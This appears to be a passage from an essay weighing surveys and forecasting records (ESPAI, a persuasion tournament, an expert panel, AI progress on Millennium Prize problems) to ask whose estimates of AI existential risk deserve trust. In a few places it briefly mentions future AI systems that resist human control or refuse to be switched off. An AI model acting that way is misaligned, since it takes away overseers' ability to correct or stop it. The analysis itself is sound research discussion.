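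The audience of the Harvard event in March 2026 showed no such association. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Before the talk, people who had heard little about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal. People who attended apparently tended to give high estimates regardless of how much they knew.

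Knowledge may still matter, because self-selection can hide a connection as well as create one. Someone who knows nothing about AI risk is unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title unless the idea already worries them, while a well-read sceptic might come to argue. In the general population, people who know little about AI risk and people who know a lot might have given very different answers.

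### The charge that the worried misunderstand AI

Many ML researchers also attribute other people's concerns about AI to ignorance. In the 2023 ESPAI, 671 of them answered a question about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". In the 2022 survey, those two answers totaled 59%. If these respondents had safety researchers in mind and are right, safety researchers worry more because they know less, at least about AI itself.

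The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, as Grace (2017) pointed out about the same question in the 2016 survey. "People's concerns" could mean a technical argument by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, or newspaper stories about killer robots. In 2016, 74 respondents also described the misunderstandings they had in mind. As Grace read them, the most common complaint was that AI's successes were narrow, that the problems had to be very well specified, and that nobody knew how to build anything general. This led her to conclude tentatively that general AI was further off than she had thought.

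She also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. Many AI researchers assume that nobody should worry about a problem decades before it arrives, so when they meet someone who is worried, they infer that this person expects dangerous AI soon. ML researchers have since become much less sure that general AI is far away. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

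Other answers from 2023 suggest that most respondents did not think safety research as a whole rested on a mistake, and so were not thinking of it when they complained of misunderstandings. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system may follow its instructions exactly and still produce something nobody wanted. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 70% of those asked about safety research wanted society to prioritize it more.

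There is a little direct evidence that safety researchers know less machine learning. The safety researchers in Field's study were slightly less familiar than the academics and engineers with the technical terms he listed, particularly harder ones such as "Markov random fields", a family of statistical models. But these were again a handful of people from one fellowship, and it is not obvious why knowing less about Markov random fields would distort someone's view of whether future systems will accept being switched off.

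The most experienced ML researchers are slightly less worried than the rest, as we would expect if knowing more machine learning reduced worry. In the 2023 survey, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, the share was 56%, close to the overall figure. The lower share among those with long experience may also be due to age or generation.

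### Does hearing the arguments change minds?

Field ran a small experiment that avoided self-selection. A computer randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, so participants who were already worried about AI were no more likely than others to get a warning. Three of the readings were warnings: an essay by Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

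Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount, and very different texts had much the same effect. Field suggests that people hold settled worldviews on the subject and may be defensive about them. The result also seems to conflict with his other suggestion, that much scepticism comes from not having met the arguments, since reading one made so little difference. But the experiment is weak evidence either way. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the reading was meant to take less than five minutes, whereas safety researchers have usually spent years on the literature.

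The Harvard session was longer, at about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from about 50% to 57%.

The participants who knew least about the subject raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was only 3 points. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This is roughly what one would expect if the arguments persuade people only once, so that those who already know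 them have no further reason to update. The newcomers also ended up with higher estimates than the people who knew the subject well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that worry simply keeps growing with knowledge.

The study had no comparison group, however, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. More importantly, the listeners had all chosen to come. The study shows that the case for AI risk can change the views of willing listeners who have not heard much of it before. Most of Field's participants had not chosen the subject, and a few minutes of reading barely changed their views. A proper test would pay a random sample of ML researchers to spend several weeks on the best arguments from both sides, then compare their estimates with those of colleagues paid to read about something else.

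## Forecasting records and what they can test

Surveyors could also ignore people's fields and ask whoever has forecast most accurately. The obvious candidates are superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. They usually earned that record in geopolitical tournaments, so they were not selected for worrying about AI. Forecasting records might also show whether ML researchers or safety researchers have better judgement, if both groups have made predictions that anyone can check.

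### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to see whether people with opposing views on existential risk could change each other's minds. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts came from various fields related to existential risk, not only AI.

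Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so nobody gained by misleading others. These rewards suit questions that will be resolved soon. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, and few people who made forecasts in 2022 are likely to be alive to collect one in 2100.

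The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the two groups converged minimally. It gives median estimates for the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Four months of argument with rewards is a much stronger treatment than the five minutes of reading in Field's experiment, but it also changed little. If one group had simply lacked facts that the other could supply, the estimates should have moved closer together. We can't tell from the failure to converge which group was right to keep its estimate.

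### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

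| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts, who also gave the higher estimates of extinction, look more trustworthy than the superforecasters from this table alone, but they did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts seem to have expected faster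 change in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was significant. Selecting the most accurate participants would therefore not have settled whether to believe a high estimate or a low one.

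These 38 questions may be a poor test of the judgement needed to assess AI risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do well on such questions by expecting the near future to resemble the recent past, but much of the dispute over AI is about whether it will. More results are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

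### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute now also runs a standing panel that makes monthly forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 339 experts on the panel: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in industry and 68 economists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

Safety researchers are not one of these categories. A governance specialist counts as a policy expert, and a technical safety researcher at a company like Anthropic would presumably count as industry. In the panel's first three rounds, forecasts barely differed between the four categories. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. A person's profession therefore seems to matter little to their forecasts of AI progress, but these comparisons don't show whether safety researchers differ from everyone else.

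In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Although superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, they thought this event slightly more likely than experts did. AI progress since then may have changed their minds, but this event is also far smaller than extinction. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI system that resists human control.

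The Institute also asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

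If the panel is right that rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, someone who wrongly expects slow progress will also underestimate the risk. That is a reason to check how well ML researchers have forecast progress.

### ML researchers and the Millennium Prize problems

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked ML researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, with about 250 people estimating each task. The task forecast to take longest was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the aggregate forecast, it had a 50% chance of becoming feasible within 27 years, or by about 2050.

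AI systems helped solve two Millennium problems within about three years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

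However, the survey question required more than "solved with AI". It described a system that receives a list of unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". The Riemann proof does not meet that condition. In a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had Claude combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided it to the right analogous situation, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses the months of expert guidance and argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone.

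The Navier–Stokes case comes closer, and almost exactly matches the situation in the survey question. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, and that the agents had a proof after about 88 hours. But staff intervened. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. People therefore decided where to direct the effort, although the mathematics in these later prompts came from the agents.

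Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This doesn't count against the result in the same way, since human mathematicians rely on earlier papers too.

The forecast looks much too late, although a strict judge could say that nobody has yet met the survey's condition. By the survey's definition, a task is feasible once a leading lab could do it in under a year if it chose to. A fully unaided solution by the end of 2027 would therefore mean that the task became feasible about now. The need for guidance also seems to be shrinking. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt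 each.

One early success can't discredit a forecast by itself, because the 27 years was the midpoint of a wide spread of possible dates. It also doesn't single out ML researchers, since nearly everyone was surprised:

- In 2025, the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That wording allows human help, so the event came about 14 years before the deadline.
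- On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, for an AI "operating independently" and a published, peer-reviewed solution. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035.
- Superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports. They already knew about Navier–Stokes.

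The Metaculus median was about 15 years earlier than the ML researchers' date, even though the Metaculus question was worded more strictly. But that question opened a year after the survey, and 17 people are a small group. The record is a reason to distrust ML researchers' long-range capability forecasts, but it does not show that safety researchers would have done better.

### The nearest thing to a record for safety researchers

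There seems to be no set of dated forecasts by a defined sample of safety researchers to compare with ESPAI's. The closest substitute is a review by Epoch AI, a research group, with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. It covers forecasts about the end of 2025 by 421 people. Most were recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and many were junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. These views are common among safety researchers, but they don't show that the forecasters were safety researchers.

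| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

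The forecasters did fairly well on the benchmarks, and their errors were not all alarmist. They overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue and hacking skill. OpenAI also raised its rating of the biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons risk from its models from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

This is better than the ML researchers' performance on the Millennium problems, but the comparison is unfair because forecasting to the end of the same year is much easier than forecasting decades ahead, and these forecasters could see the latest scores. Timing mattered a great deal even within the year. On FrontierMath, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model forecast scores that were far too low, while those who answered afterwards slightly overshot. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate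 on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. In a fair test, ML researchers and safety researchers would answer the same questions on the same day.

### Why accuracy about capabilities may not carry over

Even a group that forecast every benchmark correctly could be wrong about extinction, which also depends on the goals of future systems and on how people respond to them. For example, two people could have predicted the date of the Riemann proof perfectly and still disagree about how widely the methods behind it will work. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" because he expects those methods to work for anything that can be tested, including AI research. Williams thinks that may be right, but also that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

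The proposal to ask whoever forecasts best might now mean asking AI systems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their performance drops on other kinds. They can also be overconfident. In an example that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

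Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% for a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 25%. If none occurs, they had given probabilities of 95% and 75% to what happened, so the evidence favours the lower estimate by only

0.95 / 0.75 ≈ 1.27 to 1.

Someone who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right would be 56% confident in the lower estimate after more than seventy years without a catastrophe. If both forecasters spread their risk evenly over the years to 2100, a decade without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.03 to 1. By comparison, the single result at the Mathematical Olympiad favoured the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by about 3.7 to 1 (8.6 to 2.3).

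If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and another puts it at 5%, a catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to update. The only evidence people can collect about extinction is that it hasn't happened, which always favours the lower estimate. Even if 25% were exactly right, there would be a three-in-four chance that people reached 2100 and found that the 5% forecaster had the better record.

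Questions about smaller disasters distinguish between forecasters much better. On the panel's question about an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, the superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. If such an event happens by 2050, the result will favour the superforecasters by 2 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the public by about 2.2 to 1. But forecasters who agree that AI will cause accidents on this scale can still disagree about extinction, so a good score on this question would be only indirect evidence of accuracy about extinction.
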